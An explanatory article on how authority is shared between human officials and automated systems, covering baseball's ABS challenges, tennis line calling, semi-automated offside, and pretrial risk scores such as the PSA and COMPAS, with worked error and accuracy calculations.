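# Machine Rulings and Human Override in Sports Officiating and Courts

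## How humans and machines share a ruling

Computer systems now help many sports officials and judges make decisions, or can correct the decisions they make. In sport, the system usually uses cameras to track a ball or a player. In criminal courts, it more often produces a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. A machine ruling is the system's answer to a question that the official or judge has to settle, such as "out", "strike", "offside" or "release". Its weight depends on who holds final authority, the power to make the ruling that stands when the human and machine rulings differ.

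In a baseball game in New York on 26 March 2026, Freddy Peralta of the Mets threw a full-count fastball to Oneil Cruz of the Pittsburgh Pirates. A ball would send Cruz to first base, and a strike would put him out. The umpire, Adrian Johnson, called a ball. Cruz was already heading to first, according to Sports Illustrated's *There's a First Time for Everything*, when the Mets catcher, Francisco Alvarez, signalled for a challenge, which players do by tapping the cap or helmet. The Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), which tracks each pitch with twelve cameras, placed the ball inside the strike zone, and the call became strike three without Johnson having any say. Human umpires had made the final decision on every ball and strike for more than a century before that pitch, according to *Francisco Alvarez records first successful ABS challenge*, a report on the league's website. The night before,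 José Caballero of the Yankees had challenged a called strike and lost because ABS confirmed the umpire's call, according to Fox Sports' *Yankees Shortstop Jose Caballero Loses 1st ABS Challenge In MLB History* (2026).

At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which requires the money before release. In some hearings the judge has also had the output of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that uses nine facts about age and record to estimate the risks of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. A local formula then uses the scores to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The final decision "always lies with the judge", according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, the organisation that helps courts to adopt the tool. *Does AI help humans make better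 decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in the county in which the judge was shown the recommendation in randomly chosen hearings. In about a quarter of those hearings the judge went against it, usually to be more lenient.

An override is a judge's decision to set aside a machine ruling, whereas a call is overturned when a review replaces an official's initial decision, as happened with Johnson's.

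### Four ways of dividing the power to decide

| Arrangement | Who decides first | Whose ruling stands in a disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory ruling | Machine | The human's | A risk score at a bail hearing |
| Machine review | Human | The machine's | Tennis challenges; baseball's 2026 system |
| Machine decision with human exceptions | Machine | The machine's, unless a human steps in on permitted grounds | Minor-league baseball trials |
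| Full automation | Machine | The machine's | Line calls at Wimbledon since 2025 |

An advisory ruling is one item of evidence among several. At a bail hearing, the judge may also hear both lawyers, read the arresting officer's report and learn about the person's job, housing and family. APPR tells judges that their decisions must rest on the law and all the evidence. Advice can also come after a first decision. In football, a video assistant referee reviews footage of an incident the referee may already have ruled on, but the referee remains responsible for the final decision, as Scientific American's *AI Is Helping Referee Games in Major Sports Leagues, but Limitations Remain* explains. The referee may change the initial call or let it stand.

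Under the International Tennis Federation's *2026 Rules of Tennis* (2026), the chair umpire's final decision after a machine review "will be the outcome of the Electronic Review", and no player can appeal against it. A chair umpire who is certain that the system is wrong must still give its answer as the ruling. In both tennis challenges and baseball's 2026 system, the machine can correct the human, but the human cannot overrule the machine. The tennis umpire can refuse a review request that is late or unreasonable. If the system cannot produce an answer, the original call stands.

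Machine review also shifts final authority only on contested calls. Players made 10,557 challenges in baseball's 2026 regular season, an average of 4.35 a game, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. All other ball and strike calls stood as the umpire made them, including any mistakes that nobody noticed or thought worth challenging.

In minor-league trials where the automated ball-strike system called the pitches, umpires could abandon it and call the game themselves if it was slowing play, several people told Scientific American. The system took multiple seconds to call some difficult pitches, while an umpire needs less than one. MLB (Major League Baseball) replied that delays affected a "small fraction" of pitches. Umpires had this discretion only for delays, and could not use it because they thought the system had misplaced a pitch.

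Under full automation, no official makes the call. The ITF's *ELC Evaluation Procedures* (2026) define live line calling in tennis as producing a near-instantaneous call for every ball that lands out. Wimbledon has worked this way since 2025. GB News' *Wimbledon breaks tradition with introduction of new rules ahead of 2026 tournament* (2026) reported that players can use the tournament's new video review for 2026 to question the umpire's decisions as often as they like, but not to dispute an electronic line call. The chair umpire still rules on other matters, such as hindrance, where one player distracts another. If the equipment breaks down, people may take over the line calls, but this is not an override because the broken system has given no ruling to set aside. The ITF's *2025 Duties and Procedures for Officials* (2025) require play to stop, and if the fault persists, the supervisor may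 move the match, bring in line umpires or have the chair umpire call every line.

The same equipment can be used with different divisions of authority between humans and machines. Hawk-Eye's cameras are used for baseball's challenges, tennis line calling and the NBA's reviews of goaltending (illegal interference with a shot). In the NBA's reviews, a person still made the final decision when Scientific American looked into it. Accuracy was one of several considerations when Major League Baseball chose challenges over having the machine call every pitch. Its commissioner, Rob Manfred, named the players' strong preference for challenges as a key factor (MLB, 2025).

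### Facts, predictions and evaluations

How defensible a given division of rulings between humans and machines is depends on the kind of question being decided. Some questions concern a measurable fact, such as where a ball landed. Others require a prediction, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Still others require an evaluation, such as whether a tackle was reckless or a sentence fair, which means applying a standard to facts that may not be in dispute.

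Tennis officials already use a related division. The ITF procedures separate questions of fact, about what occurred, from questions of tennis law, about how the rules apply to it, and a player may appeal only questions of law to the supervisor. The two divisions do not match exactly, because a chair umpire sometimes has to decide whether a player hindered an opponent on purpose, which is a question of fact that line-calling cameras do not measure.

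Anyone with a second measurement can check a ruling on a measurable fact directly. On a clay tennis court, the ball leaves a mark that the chair umpire can inspect. Machine errors can be just as plain. During one NBA broadcast, the tracking graphics put a corner shot by Peyton Watson at 30 feet from the hoop, and Scientific American pointed out that at that distance he would have been off the court, behind the opposing team's bench. This kind of check works only if the rule is exact. For ABS, MLB defined the strike zone as a flat rectangle as wide as home plate, with a top and bottom that depend on the batter's height, so there is a definite answer to whether the ball touched the zone.

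A judge can't check a prediction at the hearing because the outcome comes later, and for many defendants the relevant outcome is never observed. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what that person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge set cash bail in 481 of 1,891 hearings, so the outcome needed to test the decision is missing for about a quarter of the cases. Those cases probably differ from the rest, because the judge chose them for cash bail.

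Even a known outcome is little help in judging a single risk score. If a tool gives a man a 10 per cent chance of missing court and he misses it, the tool may still have been right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, describes the test that does apply, which is called calibration. About one in ten of the people given a 10 per cent estimate should go on to do what the tool predicted. Because calibration tests a group of estimates, it cannot show whether the tool was right in one hearing.

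No later event can show whether an evaluation was correct. Partly for this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concentrate on risk assessment. A missed court date is a comparatively clear benchmark, while the legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award is intrinsically hard to measure. Asking a panel of experienced referees whether they too would have called a tackle reckless would measure agreement, but the whole panel might share the same mistake.

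A bail decision requires a prediction of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date and an evaluation of how high that likelihood must be to justify cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of such a threshold normative rather than empirical. Whoever wrote the formula behind the Dane County recommendations had already made that choice, because the formula combines the risk scores with factors such as the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. A judge who rejects a recommendation of cash bail may accept the prediction and disagree only about how much risk the public should bear.

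### Following a machine and rejecting it

Deference is the change in a person's decision that comes from seeing the machine's ruling. A driver who meant to take the motorway but turns off when the satnav proposes a side road has deferred, while one who would have taken the side road anyway has only agreed. The Dane County trial makes it possible to separate the two on average. The judge's decision matched the PSA recommendation in 69.9 per cent of hearings when the judge did not see it, and in 75.5 per cent when the judge did. Deference is the gap of 5.6 percentage points (with a standard error of 2.0), so treating the 75.5 per cent as a measure of the tool's influence would overstate it many times over. The gap is a net figure, because any hearings in which the recommendation put the judge off would cancel out some of those in which it won the judge over.

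Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy regulator, collects examples. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong, although they had the images in front of them. The EDPS also counts Durham, England, as a classic case because police officers there frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. That example is much weaker, since officers who judged suspects much as the tool did would have matched its ratings just as often without any bias.

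Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is more accurate than their own judgement. Someone who stops trusting a weather app after it misses one downpour, and relies on a glance at the sky instead, is showing algorithm aversion if the app is still right more often. Frequent rejection is not evidence of aversion unless the machine is known to be more accurate. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at sorting defendants by whether they would miss court or commit a new violent crime, so the judge's many overrides there are poor evidence of aversion.

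Private information consists of relevant facts available to the human but not to the machine. For example, a driver may know that a street market has closed the high street today when the satnav's map does not show it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age and charges, and the judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). *U* is what the judge notices and the data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or something in the defendant's manner that has little to do with risk. *U* is the best reason to leave final authority with a judge. But *U* and *ε* both shape the judge's impression of a defendant, so a judge who releases a man because he seemed sorry may not know which of them led to the decision. A line umpire has almost no private information about where a ball landed,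 which makes the machine's final authority on that question easier to defend.

### From 2006 to the present

Courts and probation services already had statistical risk tools dating from the 1990s when professional tennis introduced electronic review of line calls in 2006. Durham's police began using their risk tool in 2017. Minor-league baseball started testing ABS in 2019, and by 2023 the system was in every park in Triple-A, the level just below the majors. In 2025 the ATP, the men's tennis tour, adopted live line calling at all its events, and Wimbledon gave up its line judges after 147 years. The French Open was the only Grand Slam tournament to keep its line judges for 2026, according to Sky Sports' *French Open will retain human line judges for 2026*. Major League Baseball's challenge system began in March 2026, and in the first round of that season's playoffs the Philadelphia catcher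 J.T. Realmuto ended a game with a successful challenge. American college teams will have the option of challenging balls and strikes in 2027 under an experimental NCAA rule.

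## How tracking systems judge a line, a pitch or an offside

A machine ruling in sport is a calculation from camera images. Like any measurement, it has a margin of error, and it applies a version of the rule that people have made precise enough for software to follow.

### Following a ball

Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016) describes how the company's system works on a tennis court. Technicians first calibrate the cameras by recording where each one stands and points, so that any spot in a camera's picture corresponds to a known direction across the court. The process during play has six steps.

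1. Cameras around the court take pictures at the same instants. Hawk-Eye's description gives up to ten cameras. Wimbledon had about twelve in 2025, running at 340 frames a second, according to Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point*.
2. Software picks out the ball in each picture and finds its centre.
3. One picture gives the direction of the ball but not its distance. The software combines the directions from several cameras and takes the point where they meet as the ball's position, a method called triangulation.
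4. The software repeats this for every frame and fits a smooth path through the positions, which also fills the gaps between frames.
5. From the path it estimates the patch of court that the ball touched.
6. It compares that patch with a digital model of the lines. If any part of the patch overlaps a line, the ball is in.

The fifth step is difficult. A very fast serve, at 150 mph, travels about 20 cm between frames even at 340 frames a second, so the cameras may not capture the moment it lands. The ball touches the ground for less than a hundredth of a second and changes shape while it does. According to the ITF's evaluation procedures, a ball generally flattens more the faster it comes down, so a fast ball can touch a line that a slower one would have missed. The ball also slides or rolls before it leaves the ground, by an amount that depends on the angle, speed, spin and surface. The ITF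 asks manufacturers how their software deals with sliding and with a contact patch that isn't round.

Ball marks on the court are an imperfect check on a tracking system's ruling. On clay, grains moved by the ball can disturb grains it never touched, which makes the mark too large. On a hard court, the ball may not start to leave a mark until some time after it lands, which makes the mark too small.

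The ITF considers about 0.15 seconds from the bounce to the "out" call appropriate for a top-grade live line-calling system. For close calls, the scoreboard shows an animation a few seconds later. The animation is drawn from the same calculation as the call, so nobody can use it to find an error in that calculation. Wimbledon also gives each court a Review Official, a qualified umpire who watches the tracking and camera feeds and can advise the chair umpire if something unexpected happens.

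### Drawing an offside line

In football, an attacker in the opponents' half is in an offside position if, when a teammate plays the ball, any part of the attacker's head, body or feet is closer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. Arms do not count. A tracking system therefore has to locate parts of both players' bodies and identify the moment of the pass.

*Semi-Automated Offside Technology in Professional Football* (2025) describes how these systems judge offside. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it recommends explainable AI, which its author's employer specialises in. In FIFA's World Cup version, twelve cameras film the match at 50 frames a second and software locates 29 points on each player's body. A sensor in the ball can detect the moment of the kick. The top Spanish, English and Italian leagues cannot use such balls, according to the preprint,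 so an operator chooses the frame in which the passer kicks the ball. The software then compares the attacker's position with that of the second-last opponent and draws a virtual line across the pitch. The technology is called "semi-automated" because operators check the frame, the players' identities, the tracking and the final line.

Some of those checks matter more than the precision of the cameras. When Celta Vigo played Alavés in August 2024, the system drew the line from the wrong defender and the officials disallowed a Celta goal, although a deeper defender had kept the scorer onside. The Spanish referees' committee admitted the mistake, which more accurate body points would not have prevented.

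The choice of frame has its own cost. At 50 frames a second, the frames are 0.02 seconds apart, and a player sprinting at 8 metres a second covers

8 m/s × 0.02 s = 0.16 m,

or 16 cm, between one frame and the next. If the operator always picks the frame nearest to the kick, the error is at most half of that, 8 cm. But offside depends on the gap between two players, who are often running in opposite directions. If the defender is moving upfield at 4 metres a second, the gap changes by 24 cm between frames. Doubling the frame rate halves all these distances. Software can also estimate where the players were between two frames, but only if it has an accurate time for the kick.

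The preprint puts the total uncertainty at 34 cm, by taking the square root of the sum of the squares of the 16 cm, 28 cm for blurred images and 10 cm for calibration. That total is too rough to rely on, because the 28 cm assumes a single high-definition picture stretched over 68 metres of pitch, although the system combines twelve cameras, and the 16 cm is the whole distance moved between two frames rather than a typical error.

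When the Premier League adopted semi-automated offside, it promised "quicker and consistent placement of the virtual offside line" in a statement quoted in Communications of the ACM. A line placed quickly and consistently can still be based on a frame taken slightly too early.

### Writing a strike zone for a machine

Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a space above home plate, which is a five-sided slab 17 inches wide and deep. The zone extends from the hollow beneath the batter's kneecap to midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, as the batter stands ready to swing. An umpire can work with that description, but software needs a number for every part of it and a decision about which moment of the stance counts.

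Major League Baseball chose to base its automated strike zone on the batter's height rather than his stance. According to Sports Illustrated's *How MLB's ABS Challenge System Works*, the zone is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, with its top at 53.5 per cent of the batter's height and its bottom at 27 per cent. Independent testers measure each player standing upright without cleats. For a batter six feet tall, the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

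The automated ball-strike system (ABS) applies a different rule from the rulebook, although the two look alike. ABS judges a pitch only at the middle of the plate, so a curveball that clips the front of the rulebook's zone and drops below it before the middle is a strike under the rulebook but a ball under ABS.

In 2024, Korea's KBO League became the first top-level league to have a machine call its pitches. It used yet another definition of the strike zone, and *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball Strike System in Professional Baseball* (Lee, Han and Ko, 2024) gives the dimensions.

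| | MLB, 2026 | KBO, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 43.2 cm (17 inches) | 47.2 cm |
| Top, as a share of height | 53.5% | 56.35% |
| Bottom, as a share of height | 27% | 27.64% |
| Top for a batter of 180 cm | 96.3 cm | 101.4 cm |
| Where the ball must be in the zone | Middle of the plate | Middle and back of the plate |

If the bottom of the ball passes 99 cm above the middle of the plate on a pitch to that batter, the American system would rule it a ball and the Korean system would rule it a strike, and both rulings would be accurate under their own league's definition of the strike zone.

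Lee and colleagues used records from 2,515 Korean games to compare the zone that umpires called in 2021–2023 with the machine's zone in the first half of 2024. They fitted the same formula to each set of calls:

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(*d* − α)))

*d* = (|*x* − *x*₀|^*r* + |(*y* − *y*₀)/λ|^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Here *x* and *y* are the pitch's horizontal and vertical positions, (*x*₀, *y*₀) is the centre of the zone, and *d* measures the pitch's distance from that centre. The zone's half-width is α and its half-height is αλ. At the zone's edge, where *d* equals α, a strike and a ball are equally likely. When β is large, calls switch abruptly from strike to ball at the edge. An exponent *r* of 2 makes the zone an ellipse, and larger values make it closer to a rectangle.

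The machine's strike zone was narrower and slightly higher than the umpires', with squarer corners and much sharper edges. The two zones differed mainly near the boundary, which Lee and colleagues examined in strips three inches wide. Just inside the top of the zone, umpires called 57 per cent of pitches strikes in 2023, and the machine called 80 per cent strikes in 2024. For high curveballs, the figure rose from 46 to 85 per cent, probably because people find it hard to place a ball that drops sharply near the plate. Just below the zone, strike calls on four-seam fastballs, the standard straight fastball, fell from 14 to 1 per cent.

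Lee and colleagues used a different strike zone from the one the automated system applies, which explains some of these figures, including why the system called only 80 per cent of pitches inside the zone strikes. They used a single zone based on the league's average batter, about 180 cm tall, so a pitch inside that zone could be too high for a short batter. They also checked pitches only at the middle of the plate, while the Korean system checks them at the back as well. The comparison covers different seasons and therefore different pitches, and the league had expanded the official zone for the automated system, so part of the change comes from the larger zone.

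The finding about consistency is stronger. The five busiest umpires called visibly different zones in the same season, and individual umpires' zones changed from year to year. The machine's zone barely varied between games or pitch types. Batters swung at pitches near the edges about as often as before, but pitchers threw more four-seam fastballs high in the zone with two balls and two strikes.

### How often a close call is right

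Hawk-Eye has published two figures for its average error in tennis. Its website gave 3.6 mm in 2008, and *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) still cites that figure when it treats the system's readings as the truth. The company's 2016 description gives 2.6 mm, from ITF tests in 2006 that compared the system with a high-speed camera on the playing surface. Both errors are small compared with the 67 mm diameter of the ball, but many disputed balls land within a few millimetres of the edge of the line.

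The average error alone does not give the chance that a particular call is right. To estimate that chance, Collins and Evans assumed in their 2008 paper *You cannot be serious!* that errors along one axis follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. The average size of such an error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/π), or about 0.8, so an average of 3.6 mm implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 mm.

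Suppose the system measures a ball as 3 mm out. The call is wrong only if the measurement is at least 3 mm too far out, or 0.67 standard deviations. Errors that large in that direction occur about 25 per cent of the time, so the call has about a 75 per cent chance of being right. For a ball measured 10 mm out, the chance is about 99 per cent. Using the smaller published error raises both chances.

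| Measured distance from the edge | Chance the call is right, average error 3.6 mm | Chance the call is right, average error 2.6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 59% | 62% |
| 3 mm | 75% | 82% |
| 5 mm | 87% | 94% |
| 10 mm | 99% | 99.9% |

Besides the bell curve, these percentages depend on the assumptions that the system doesn't tend to place balls too far in or out, that its errors are as large for a lob as for a serve, and that nothing apart from the measurement makes the ball more likely to have been in or out. A line judge's clear view of the bounce would be extra evidence, and could raise or lower the percentages.

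The calculation also treats the 3.6 mm as the error at right angles to the line. If it is instead the straight-line distance between the measured and true positions on the court, with errors equally large along and across the line, the standard deviation across the line is only about 2.9 mm. A ball measured 3 mm out would then actually be out about 85 per cent of the time.

### An estimate shown as a fact

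In the 2007 Wimbledon final, officials called a shot by Rafael Nadal out. He challenged, and Hawk-Eye's replay showed the ball touching the baseline by 1 mm, so the call was overturned. His opponent, Roger Federer, asked the umpire whether the machine could be turned off. Under the assumptions behind the 3.6 mm column, the new call had about a 59 per cent chance of being right. In its analysis, the company behind Hawk-Eye accepted that it could not prove the ball was in, only that it was likely in by 1 mm.

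Collins and Evans object to how broadcasters present such calls. Spectators see a sharp picture of a ball touching a line and can easily mistake it for a recording, when it is a reconstruction from imperfect data. Collins and Evans also doubt that a millimetre means much on grass, where the painted edge is ragged and the ball is furry. They propose drawing an error circle around the ball, giving a confidence level for each call and putting a warning on every simulated image.

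For calls with less than, say, 99 per cent confidence, they suggested several rules, including replaying the point. With a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, that threshold would cover every ball measured within about 10 mm of the line's edge. Under the replay rule, a player who hit a winner onto the outside of the line would often have to play the point again.

Collins and Evans also want machines to reproduce people's systematic errors while reducing random ones, which is harder to accept. For example, when a fast ball touches the edge of the line and skids, people tend to see it as out, an error Collins and Evans call systematic because it goes the same way each time. Under their proposal, Federer would have won the challenge even if Nadal's ball had touched the line. They argue that this would keep the professional game close to the one everyone else plays without cameras. But under the written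 rule, a ball that touches the line is good, and players can learn to keep playing until they hear a call. At tournaments that no longer use line judges, the machine would have to copy the mistakes line judges used to make.

A sport could also define "in" by the machine's ruling, which would end arguments about accuracy. Collins and Evans compare this with the bails in cricket, the small pieces of wood on top of the stumps. If the ball brushes the stumps and no bail falls, the batter is not out, and nobody calls the bails inaccurate. Baseball is closer to this than tennis because its strike zone has no painted edge to check the software against, but the system can still misplace the ball.

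The main reply to Collins and Evans is that tracking systems are fairer. Sean Carey of the US Tennis Association told Communications of the ACM that the association uses the technology for "the fairest and most even calls". A small error that is the same for both players gives neither an advantage, whereas a human error may be larger and may depend on who is officiating. The Korean strike zones support that argument. So does a count, cited by Lee and colleagues, of 34,294 wrong ball and strike calls by major-league umpires in 2018, about 14 a game. Collins and Evans accept that systems like Hawk-Eye almost certainly make smaller random errors than officials, at least away from a critical edge, and avoid the bizarre mistakes officials make when their attention lapses.

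The reply is a good reason to let the machine make the call, but it doesn't justify leaving the margin of error off the replay, since a tournament could show "in, 59 per cent" and still treat the ruling as final. The reply also depends on the error being the same for every shot, which can't be determined from an average. Collins and Evans suspected that errors were larger along the path of a fast ball than across it. If so, the system would be less reliable for a hard drive landing near the baseline than for the same drive landing near a sideline.

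Their later work is more favorable to cricket. The title of a 2012 paper in Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, a record of the dispute, says that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly. Cricket's "umpire's call" rule leaves marginal predictions with the umpire.

### Who tests the systems

Tennis's governing bodies set and oversee the accuracy tests for electronic line-calling systems, and the companies that make the systems pay for the tests. The ITF's *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025) assigns Gold systems to elite events such as the Grand Slams, and Silver and Bronze systems to lower levels. A joint committee of the ITF, the men's and women's tours and the Grand Slams assesses Gold systems, and the ITF assesses the others.

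In the accuracy test, a ball cannon usually stands three to five metres from the target and fires at five or more places on the court. At least ten balls at each place must land within 100 mm of the line's outer edge. Calibrated high-speed video gives the true landing point to the nearest millimetre. For Gold systems the testers record the average error at each place and the largest single error. Hard, grass and clay courts need separate tests. PlayReplay's system reached Silver level for live calls on hard courts in February 2026, according to the ITF's *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system gets real-time silver status* (2026).

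A system can be wrong about a very close ball and still pass, because the ITF scores calls "within the stated tolerance". In 2008 the ITF told Collins and Evans that it accepted a wrong call if the ball landed within 5 mm of the line's outer edge and the system's measurement was no more than 10 mm off. A ball 4 mm out that the system measured as 2 mm in was therefore acceptable, but one measured as 8 mm in was not. A full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 balls, of which about a tenth landed within 5 mm of the line, so only ten or so balls tested the closest calls.

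A separate audit covers larger failures in real matches. A Gold system for live calls may have no more than one missed or incorrect call in 12 hours of operation, and a Gold system for challenges no more than one in 120 hours. Auditors compare the system's data with match video and count a call as incorrect only when it was clearly wrong. They would not catch a ball misplaced by 3 mm, but they would catch a bounce that the system failed to record, as happened at Wimbledon in 2025 after operators switched off part of the system by mistake. Three unresolved failures to meet the requirements lead to suspension.

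The ITF also checks whether tracking products comply with the rules of tennis, so its approval does not always mean that a product is accurate. The ITF's *PAT Approval report* for one such product warns that approval does not establish the reliability of the product's "in" and "out" decisions.

Football clubs have less information, according to the offside preprint, which reports that nobody publishes the cameras' calibration data and that clubs cannot get the raw tracking data behind a decision. It proposes that officials treat an offside within the margin of error as too close to call and give the attacker the benefit of the doubt. That would require a reliable figure for the margin, and the preprint's own figure of 34 cm would let attackers stand a foot beyond the last defender.

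## How risk scores and machine-written drafts reach a judge

Unlike a line-calling system, which measures something that has already happened, a bail tool compares a defendant with people released in the past. Staff produce the scores before the hearing. In New Orleans, intake specialists score adults who arrive at the jail accused of a new crime and are due to see a judge about release, according to the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024). They do not score people arrested only on warrants or released on a preset bond.

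### From nine facts to three scores

The PSA, the tool tested in Dane County, needs no interview. In most places, staff look up its nine facts in local databases, and software adds up the points. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR, 2022) forbids courts to calculate the scores by hand. Multnomah County, Oregon, switched to the PSA in June 2023 because its previous tool required staff to ask each person three questions in jail, which limited how many people they could score. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the PSA in that county, sets out the points.

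| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or under |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Past felony conviction | (counted above) | 1 | (counted above) |
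| Past violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date before that | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The software converts each of the first two totals into a score from 1 to 6. Some totals share a score. For example, 3 and 4 points for missed court both become a 4, because the tool's developers found no discernible difference between the two groups. The third total produces only a yes-or-no "violence flag", which appears at 4 points.

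Suppose a 21-year-old man is arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he has missed court twice in the past two years.

Missed court: 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 points, a score of 5

New arrest: 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8 points, a score of 5

New violent arrest: 1 + 1 = 2 points, no flag

The shoplifting charge adds nothing to any of these. If he were 23, he would lose the two points for age and his new-arrest score would fall to 4.

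Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) reports that the developers chose the factors by analysing about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. The points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, rounded to whole numbers. The outcomes in the data are events that officials recorded. APPR's *How the PSA Works* defines a new arrest to include a citation or summons, and counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Two people who behave identically can therefore have different recorded outcomes if police patrol one person's street more heavily.

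### From scores to a recommendation

The PSA produces scores without recommending release or detention. Local officials draw up a table, with one score along the top and the other down the side, and write a recommendation for each combination. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and jail staff take part.

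The shoplifter's two scores of 5 lead to very different recommendations. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* (undated) would send him to a detention hearing. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), written for Arizona, would recommend the strictest conditions if the judge released him. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* would place him on a release level, as would a sample matrix from the Calaveras County Superior Court and Probation Department in California.

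| Table | Recommendation for a man with two scores of 5 |
|---|---|
| New Orleans | Detention hearing, with maximum supervision if released |
| Arizona, 2015 | Maximum conditions if released |
| Boone County | Release with weekly check-ins |
| Calaveras County | Release with check-ins by phone |

The officials who wrote each table decided whether the man counts as someone to release, and the statistics don't explain these differences. In New Orleans, being two years older would have moved him from a detention hearing to release with intensive supervision.

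Other policy choices are less visible. Arizona's table adds the two scores and recommends the strictest conditions for totals of 9 or more. Adding them treats a step up the missed-court scale as equal to a step up the new-arrest scale, although a community may care much more about one outcome than the other.

Arizona's framework also bypassed the scores for some charges. A charge of murder or robbery led straight to the strictest recommendation, and a charge of stalking or arson raised the recommendation by one level. The case for such rules is that someone with no record will score very low even when facing a first-degree violent charge. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research and the tool's funder oppose automatic increases because the increases undermine the tool's research basis and base a presumption on the charge alone. Their objection is persuasive if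 the aim is to predict whether a person will be arrested again. But officials may worry more about how serious a new offence would be than about how likely it is, and the new-arrest score does not measure seriousness.

Under the same guidance, courts should leave detention and cash bail out of their tables and avoid colouring any cell orange or red, because those colours might alarm judges. Multnomah County's table omits detention and cash bail. It sets only how closely to monitor someone after release, from no contact to weekly phone calls and possibly a monthly visit. The county calculates the violence flag but leaves it out of the report to the judge because officials feared it would mislead.

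### COMPAS and the secret formula

COMPAS, another American risk tool, differs from the PSA in that its owner, the company Equivant, does not publish the full formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum of facts. The formula therefore seems to be secret for commercial reasons and not because it is too complicated to explain.

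Keeping a risk score's formula secret matters most when a record is wrong. Publishing the formula does not make it more accurate, but it lets a defence lawyer work out how an error changed the score. If a clerk enters someone else's missed court date in a PSA record, the lawyer can see the entry, calculate that it added two points and tell the judge what the score should have been. The COMPAS formula is secret, so a lawyer who finds an error in a COMPAS record may not be able to show whether it changed the score. Eric Loomis raised this problem in his challenge to a Wisconsin sentence.

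### What an accuracy figure means

Researchers usually grade risk tools by the AUC, or area under the curve, which measures how well a tool ranks people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court got a higher score than a randomly chosen one who attended, counting a tie as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Those tools would put about two in three such pairs in the right order, or slightly more.

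Suppose judges release 1,000 defendants and 200 of them miss court. A tool flags 60 per cent of those 200 and 30 per cent of the other 800.

| | Missed court | Attended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 560 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 360 people flagged, 120 miss court, which is one third. Among the others the figure is one in eight. The flag is informative, but two out of three people who receive it would have come to court. Because this tool sorts people into only two groups, its AUC is easy to calculate:

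AUC = (1 + 0.60 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.65

That is within the range the review found. Counting correct predictions would be misleading, because this tool makes correct predictions for 680 people, while a tool that flagged nobody would make them for 800.

The threshold is the score at which a person gets the flag. A higher threshold might flag 30 per cent of the people who miss court and 10 per cent of the rest. The tool would then flag 140 people, and 60 of them, or 43 per cent, would miss court. Compared with the first threshold, it would flag 160 fewer people who attend court and 60 fewer who miss it. The AUC cannot show which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

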